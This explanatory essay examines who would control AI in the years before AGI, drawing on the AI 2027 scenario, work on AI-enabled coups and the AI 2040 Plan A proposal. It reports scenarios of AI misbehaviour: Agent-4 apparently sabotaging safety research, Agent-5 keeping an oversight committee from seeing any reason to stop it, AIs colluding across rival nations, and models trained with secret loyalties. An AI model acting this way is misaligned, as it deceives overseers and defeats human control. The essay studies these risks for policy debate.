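| Mid-2028, slowdown ending | A larger committee, including the president | The merged American project | Apparently |

In the AI 2027 scenario, about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do at the start of 2027, as do Chinese spies. Only 10 of the employees work on giving the AI the right goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to step in. Britain has an agreement to see models before OpenBrain deploys them, but the agreement counts only public release as deployment, so British officials never see the models that OpenBrain keeps for itself.

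In the story, China steals Agent-2's weights in under two hours by copying small pieces from about 25 servers. But by August, China's researchers are working at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because they have fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together.

OpenBrain loses control of its AI through training. Agent-4 learns to succeed at hard tasks, but training rewards honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. OpenBrain's safety team then circulates a written warning, but the evidence is inconclusive, and China is two months behind.

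After someone leaks the safety team's warning to the press, the government insists on a joint committee, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members' votes determine which ending occurs.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own interests. The committee still has the authority to stop Agent-5, but Agent-5 makes sure the committee never sees a reason to. By 2029 the American and Chinese AIs have made a deal with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

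In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing their thoughts, catches them contradicting each other and shuts Agent-4 down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close five rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, giving it half the world's total. The new committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials. All of them must approve any change to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI. The committee gives both main parties equal help from the AI in the 2028 election.

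That leaves 10 to 20 people with power over an AI that could keep them in charge permanently. Kokotajlo and colleagues think these people could plausibly either hand that power to Congress or keep it.

This story differs from the situation in December 2026 in two ways that affect how much of it to rely on. In the story, one company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now close together. The real US government also restricted a leading company's models in June 2026, well before the government in the story set up a committee. Neither difference affects the story's points about secrecy. The cryptography findings show that a small group can already know about an important AI discovery before anyone else does.

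### The argument that a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Davidson explains their reasoning at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The argument has four premises:

1. AI will be able to do the work for which people seizing power now need many helpers.
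2. It will obey a small group even when that group is acting illegally.
3. The group can get this control before others notice or catch up.
4. Someone in that position will be willing to use it.

The first premise matters because the people a plot needs can refuse to take part or can reveal it. If each person independently had a 5% chance of exposing the plot, one that needed 100 people would have a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one that needed three would have an 86% chance. AIs that replaced soldiers, officials and engineers would remove much of this protection.

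Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal only to the head of state. A company's leaders might train secret loyalties into a model, which would behave normally until it was running weapons or government departments. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill in hacking, strategy or weapons design to gain power gradually.

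If an AI's rules openly tell it to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could also order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so training the AI to obey the law might not prevent it.

Each premise can be disputed. No current AI could replace an army or a civil service, and governments may adopt AI slowly even after AGI exists. These are good reasons to expect a delay between AGI and any military coup. They give less reason to expect a delay before AI is used for hacking, propaganda and political strategy, which don't require robots.

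Developers could also train AIs to refuse to help with a coup. An AI that can be loyal to one person can probably learn to respect the law instead, and to report secret attempts to change its successors' goals. Plotters would also have to trust the AI with enormous power while removing the people who might restrain it. If its real goals differed from theirs, the coup could put the AI in power instead of them. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it is also a danger to everyone else.

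The third premise seems the most uncertain, because it depends on how well insiders can watch one another. A secret loyalty is easier to find if researchers can read a model's reasoning, and a plot is harder to plan if several people can see how everyone uses the AI. The fourth premise requires only one willing person in the right position, but that person may need colleagues to go along with the plot.

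### Whether rivals and governments would prevent it

The opposing view is that nobody could get far enough ahead to seize power. Three American companies have models of similar strength, and downloadable models are only months behind. If one company's leaders tried to seize power, their rivals would have comparable AI and strong reasons to resist, and the government could shut down the company's products the same day.

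This argument is good as long as the leads stay small, but a small lead in time can become a large lead in ability. Suppose a company automates its research and its progress becomes ten times as fast, while its nearest rival reaches the same point three months later. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If Erdil is right that limited chips will keep the feedback loop weak, the gap stays much smaller and rivalry remains a strong check. The danger of a coup therefore depends partly on how strong the feedback loop will be, an unanswered question that also affects when AGI arrives.

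A government's power over AI companies protects against misuse only if the government isn't the one misusing AI. A president who wanted to misuse it could use export controls against a company that objected, or direct chips to one that cooperated. Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that companies can restrain a government too. But competition weakens that restraint, because a government that one company turns down can go to another.

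Merging the leading projects, as in *AI 2027*, might make weights easier to protect and a pause easier to agree on, since fewer people would have to consent, but those few people would have no domestic competitor to stop them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and not as advice, recommended the opposite in July 2026. Its plan for delaying superintelligence would spread power across more companies and countries and force AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Spreading power makes a coup harder, but each additional company or country with advanced AI might have its weights stolen or refuse to slow down.

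## Who would control AI in 2039 if AGI came in 2040

At the end of 2026, 2040 is as far in the future as 2012 is in the past. Two of the three companies that now lead, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not exist in 2012, and DeepMind was a start-up that Google had not yet bought. But a careful observer might have guessed that the work would be expensive and that much of it would happen in the United States. People trying to imagine 2039 can likewise reason about governments, chip factories and why AGI took so long, but hardly at all about which company will be ahead.

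### What a few more years could change

In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 with one in which it arrives in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president as now, and the main companies and technologies would be much the same. In that case, Ord would bet on something like *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly letting AI improve itself. By 2035 far more could have changed. The left column below lists changes Ord considers possible, and the right column is an inference about who would gain control as a result of each.

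| What may have happened by 2035 | Who would gain control |
|---|---|
| A bubble bursts and ruins today's leading companies | Whoever buys their chips and hires their staff |
| China builds a strong chip industry | China's government and companies |
| China invades Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips | Countries with working chip factories elsewhere |
| Unemployment passes 10% because of AI | Politicians who promise to restrain AI companies |
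| People stop believing warnings about AI | Developers, who would face less scrutiny |

Ord thinks American export controls may have backfired by 2035, because they give China a reason to make its own chips and 13 years to get good at it. The White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls, but with earlier dates in mind. By 2039 China would have had 17 years. Americans will have elected a president three more times by then.

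Ord concludes that people who take late dates for AGI seriously should spend less time following who is ahead in AI. He also thinks they should be more open to policies that wouldn't work today, since public opinion could make very different laws possible.

### Three routes to a late date

AGI might not arrive until 2040 because it is hard to build, because a war or financial collapse interrupts the work, or because governments hold it back. The illustrative calculation for 2040 gave these causes probabilities of 41%, 25% and 25%. Every entry in the next table is an inference from the cause of the delay.

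| Part of control | AGI is hard to build | War or collapse | Governments hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and boards | Many ordinary companies | Survivors with cash or state support | Licensed companies, or a state project |
| Chips and power | Many owners in many countries | Rich companies after a crash, governments after a war | Private owners, but inspectors can stop them |
| Model weights | Many holders | Many have old models, few have new ones | Licensed data centres |
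| Training rules | Companies, within national laws | Companies after a crash, armed forces after a war | The governments that set the limits |
| State authority | Ordinary regulators | Leaders with emergency powers | Whoever enforces the delay |
| Obedience | Long experience with similar systems | Little new safety research | More time for safety research |

If AGI is hard to build, the ability to make good AI would probably spread over time. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which American investment stalls, Europe builds on open models, and people run smaller, cheaper models on their own machines. The scenario wrongly has models still making basic reasoning errors in 2026, but a plateau in the 2030s could have similar effects.

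Slow progress also makes a lead less valuable. If growth in both chips and algorithms slowed, AI might improve at 38% of its old pace. A company three months ahead would then lead by only about five weeks of progress at the old pace.

But the obstacle might be a single missing idea. Suppose a company discovers in 2039 how to make models learn as efficiently as people do. The world would probably have far more chips than it has now, and the company could rent as many as possible and apply its discovery to them before anyone else understood it. Control of AI, after being widely spread for a decade, could then become concentrated within months.

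Who would control AI after an interruption depends largely on the kind of interruption. If a crash bankrupted OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms that rent them computing power would still own the data centres. A war over Taiwan would put governments in charge of a scarce supply of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* names Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few companies whose factories can make AI chips, so each government would have a domestic manufacturer to direct. After either kind of interruption, anyone who had already downloaded a good model could still run it, but few could afford to train a better one.

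A deliberate delay is different because it can't happen unless someone already has enough control to stop the work, and keeps it for years.

### A plan for a deliberate delay

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommended such a delay. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. According to *AI 2040*, the project's announcement of the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the story if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

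The 2040 in the title is the date of superintelligence. In the scenario, AGI, meaning AIs as capable as top human experts, arrives about five years earlier, in the mid-2030s. The year before AGI is therefore about 2034, and 2039 is the year before superintelligence. The two governments jointly limit AI in both years, so the scenario still illustrates who could control AI before AGI if governments delayed it.

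AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the story. Kokotajlo explained the new president's options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States could race ahead, slow down only as much as its lead over China allows, slow down while sabotaging Chinese projects, or try to shut down AI development altogether. Plan A is to agree with China that both will slow down. In the versions where the countries keep racing, talks fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance.

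*Plan A* assumes that America makes only good decisions but that China acts in its own interest. It predicts that China would agree to a deal because China shares many of America's fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would help it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes critics who doubt this. One thinks China would accept equality but not an agreement that kept it behind, and another adds that America would insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal is possible. Mowshowitz replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until the two sides signed them.

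### How the two countries would check on each other

The agreement would work even if the United States and China didn't trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by searching for data centres, which are hard to hide because some use as much electricity as a power station produces. All the chips would then go to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect.

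Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, it would cost less than $10 billion at first and then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The remaining chips could supply a secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began hiding chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The paper also estimates that a project of about that size would take more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion.

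That estimate depends on whether AIs or humans do the research. OpenAI and Anthropic are getting about a third of new AI computing power, or a sixth each if they share it equally. A secret project with 1.4% of the world's total would have a twelfth as much as either company. If AIs did all the research, the project would have a twelfth of the researchers and a twelfth of the chips for experiments, so a year of one company's work would take it 12 years. If it instead had as many human researchers as that company, the same work would take three and a half years, by Cotra's rule that labour and computing power matter equally.

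Independent work on verification supports part of the plan. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check compliance with some AI agreements, and argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky. But Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. The United States and China might therefore be able to verify what happens in each other's data centres but not how each other's drones use AI.

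### Open research and many competitors

Plan A also includes "total research transparency", which would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they develop AI, including their network designs, training methods and safety techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Publishing this research would let outsiders look for dangerous practices and let other companies and countries catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, explains that it would also make it much harder for a company to hide a secret loyalty in an AI that a government or army depends on.

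The same post calls the proposal "a very tall order", because the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The post expects a more limited system, based on outside auditors. Plan A favours full publication but says the plan could work with less. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets out the choices, such as who can see algorithms, who can watch data centres in real time and how quickly they learn about new experiments.

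Companies would not publish model weights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published methods. It also argues that outsiders can learn more from training code and data than from weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. A commenter disagreed, saying that researchers have more ways of searching weights for bad behaviour. One author then acknowledged that most of the training data would sit in a closed database, which only AIs could fully inspect. People would therefore have to trust some AIs to check others.

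### Who could decide to go further

By 2039 in the scenario, companies in several countries have AIs as good as the best human experts, but none is allowed to train anything more capable. The United States and China set a limit on AI capability and raise it together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of top human experts, and they can maintain this pause for as long as safety remains unsolved.

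Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, a share of the wealth and access to the AIs. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote, and says the deal doesn't strictly need them. This delay brings India and the European Union better AI but not much more say over what happens next.

During these years, the AIs run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The paper doesn't expect these precautions to contain a superintelligence, so it recommends solving the safety problem before anyone builds one.

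In one scenario, 2039 is one of the last years in which people alone can make every decision about AI. Perhaps around 2040, when people are very certain that AIs are safe, they give the AIs the final say over a few decisions, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear missiles. The American president and China's leader still run ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to take part in a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Astral Codex Ten explains that this is for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs thought they needed until 2100, people should give them that time.

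Someone still has to decide that the AIs are ready for the handover. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan but argues that its weakest part is human conduct, not technology. An inspector can measure how much computing power a company has used, but not whether officials approved a system because it was safe or because they were tired of waiting. In comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agrees that AIs may not become wise enough for the handover by default, but hopes people will make progress on this during their years of access to AIs of roughly human ability.

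The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The plan's schedule also conflicts with the group's newer forecasts. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one author warns that secret projects become much more dangerous if a deal begins after coding is automated. In the scenario, the deal begins in time because AI still can't fully automate coding in 2028. But four months after publishing the scenario, the group's members expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed the work. If they are right, a president who takes office in 2029 will be too late to carry out the plan as written.

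Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, so slowing American research would slow both. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

### Hopes mixed with predictions

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*, published his remaining objections in the essay *Selective Optimism*. He argues that the scenario is an optimistic forecast, and that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, its two governments hand power to AIs within a few years of solving the main safety problems. Ngo would want a much slower handover, so that ordinary people could understand and agree to it.

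He also doubts that the rivalry between the United States and China will matter as much as the authors assume. He expects AI to disrupt politics within both countries long before superintelligence arrives. American parties would fear that their opponents would use AI against them, and China's leaders would fear losing control of the population. Both governments might then pass laws to slow AI for their own reasons. Leaders would find it harder to use an agreement that grew out of those laws as an excuse for gathering power at home.

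Larsen replied by pointing readers to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions. Mowshowitz says Larsen and his coauthors would also prefer a slower handover. He thinks they had to write about a race because people in Washington already see AI as one.

The authors admit in their response to Krier that they wish they had separated the two better. The scenario is therefore good evidence of what a deliberate delay would require, but weak evidence of who would control AI in 2039 if governments tried one, because real governments would make mistakes that the story leaves out.

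### Whether the government would simply take over

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario overlooked the most likely political response, a government takeover of the AI companies. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, the candidate with the simplest and most drastic proposal has an advantage, and a takeover is the simplest. The reader notes that the United States has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. The reader also argues that a president would be unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was near, and would have no reason to make a deal with China if they didn't.

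Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, has a related worry about Plan A, which gives governments equipment that monitors data centres and the power to shut down most training. He argues that the inspections would catch countries breaking the agreement but not governments abusing it, and that states have committed most of the worst crimes in history.

Plan A replies that it doesn't propose nationalising any company, and argues that the government already has most of these powers. The president can use the Defense Production Act to direct a company or export controls to block its products, and officials can already find out what happens in data centres if they want to. Plan A would show the same information to the public and other countries, which would make abuse easier to notice.

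This is a good answer to someone who thinks the plan is a disguised takeover, but it doesn't answer the reader's prediction that politicians would choose a takeover instead. Existing powers are also harder to use than the authors imply. A commenter noted that using them takes a lot of political capital and that the government may lose in court. A permanent inspection system could make intervention easier. One author conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and the group has said it is especially unsure about how America should govern AI at home.

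2039 would look very different if the US government had taken direct control of AGI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* examines this case, and the safeguards it recommends are mostly internal to the project. Under Plan A, by contrast, rival companies and a rival government would watch each other.

In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks Plan A concentrates power much less than pauses that let a few governments or companies stop everyone else while exempting themselves. Under Plan A, each of a few parties can stop everybody, including itself. Buterin is unsure, though, whether superintelligence is near enough to justify the plan.

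### Too many chips or better algorithms

Plan A's agreement stops software from improving just before an intelligence explosion, while companies go on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. If the agreement failed, the explosion could be ten times faster than without any delay.

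The factor of ten is plausible. If AIs do the research, ten times as many chips can run ten times as many researchers and experiments. Kokotajlo expects 10 to 100 times as much computing power by the time a deal might fail. A country that broke the agreement even a few months before its rival could then gain a much larger lead, so the delay would have made a sudden seizure of control easier.

One proposed answer is to make the new chips easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. The countries could also build them on neutral ground, for example America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its territory, and both would return to roughly where they started. This works only if leaders are willing to destroy machines that by then produce much of their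 countries' wealth. Canadian and Mongolian voters would also have to accept data centres built there partly because they would be easy to attack.

Another answer is to limit chips instead of algorithms. Less would have to be destroyed, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge ideas. But algorithms keep improving and spreading. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's equipment, monitoring large data centres no longer prevents it. The table shows how many chips a system that needs 100,000 today, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would need after ten years of better algorithms if the chips stayed the same.

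| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips needed after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.3x | 7,300 |
| 1.7x | 500 |
| 3x, the recently measured rate | 2 |

The last figure is probably too low, because some improvements help only very large systems and the easiest savings come first. Even so, an agreement that relies on counting chips is unlikely to last until 2040 unless algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now.

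The authors therefore chose to limit algorithms and let the number of chips grow. One of them explains that a secret project can copy a published algorithm but can't copy a data centre. Publication should also discourage research, since a company can't profit from a discovery that its competitors get immediately.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's survey still thinks Plan A is impossible. The commenter expects that hundreds of millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, well before 2040. Plan A's guards and inspectors are meant to prevent this, but they would have to succeed every year.

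Limiting algorithms also means somebody has to decide which ideas are too dangerous. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes over this between the United States and China, short of destroying each other's chips. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the decision would depend on "which president shouts louder". Replying on the LessWrong copy of 1a3orn's critique, one of the plan's authors accepted that countries would have to muddle through case by case, and invited critics to design something better. The plan therefore limits what each government can do alone but leaves the most important technical decisions to negotiation between the two.

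Some people would avoid these problems with a complete shutdown. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* argues that political momentum now favours one. The authors' main objection is that no ban lasts for ever. When the ban ended, the world would face the same choice again, perhaps with a stronger China and a harder race.

### Changes that arrive before AGI

Plan A assumes that AI transforms the economy before superintelligence exists. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that something similar could happen before AGI, with or without a deal. It compares three paths:

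- In a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Today's institutions and leaders would still be in place.
- In a turbocharged economy, AI speeds up work and research for years before AGI. Some people become extremely rich while many lose their jobs, governments struggle to keep up, and quite different groups may be in power when AGI arrives.
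- If AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, whoever uses the right systems could understand the situation far better than anyone can today. Whoever runs those systems could also mislead everyone else.

Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the silent explosion, partly because it is the easiest to picture. Today's AI already seems close to what the other two paths require, and technology rarely makes large jumps. Arrival in 2040 strengthens this argument because companies would have 13 more years to put existing AI to use. The silent explosion would remain likely only if AI stopped improving for most of that time or few people found uses for it.

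The writer L Rudolf L describes such a gradual change in *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, published in early 2025. Nobody deliberately delays AI in this scenario. By 2028 AI is superhuman at short tasks in coding, mathematics and AI research, but slow experiments and mediocre judgement about what to research hold back further progress. AI is about as good as people at long projects with unclear goals, so people still make the important decisions in companies and governments.

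One early part of the scenario was close to what happened. In the scenario, OpenAI releases a model in late 2026 that many people in Silicon Valley call AGI, but it is unreliable and bad at long tasks, so it still can't replace office workers. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but objected that progress seems to slow mysteriously around 2030. The author replied that AI keeps getting smarter, but by then most things depend on something other than intelligence. Kokotajlo would expect superintelligence within a year of the stage the scenario reaches in 2027 or 2028.

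The two scenarios differ most on whether anyone is in charge. In *AI 2040*, two governments set a limit and everyone else works within it. In *A History of the Future*, AIs mostly obey their users, but the users don't control the future, because thousands of people give thousands of AIs different orders and competition determines which results survive and grow.

In L Rudolf L's story, companies don't replace the US government. The author thinks politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and points out that there is one government but several competing companies. A reader replied that a company with automated factories and an automated army could move too quickly for a divided government to respond. Both arguments depend on how powerful the companies become before politicians are alarmed. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that officials can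 react quickly, at least when the problem is access to a product.

### Whether delay spreads control

A later date gives more people time to learn how to build advanced AI. Under Plan A, that ability spreads to many companies and countries, but the power to decide whether anyone should build it moves from the managers of a few companies to two governments.

That change could make a reckless decision much less likely. If five companies can each act alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of starting something too dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. If two governments must both agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of wanting to start it, the chance falls to 1%. In reality their decisions would not be independent, because both could believe the same optimistic advice. They could also agree on something that suits them and harms everyone else.

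The other routes spread control less reliably. If AGI is hard to build, more companies and countries will probably have good AI by 2039, but perhaps no one will have the authority to stop any of them. If a crash interrupts AI development, the owners of the surviving data centres gain power, though no one chose them. If a war interrupts it, governments gain power and may not give it up when the war ends.

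A long period of very capable AI could also weaken ordinary people under any of these arrangements. They have power now partly because workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and governments need their taxes. In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and most people live comfortably on a payment from the state. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The payment provides an income, but voters would have only elections and courts to protect their influence over AI, and they would need to secure those protections while governments still depended on their work.
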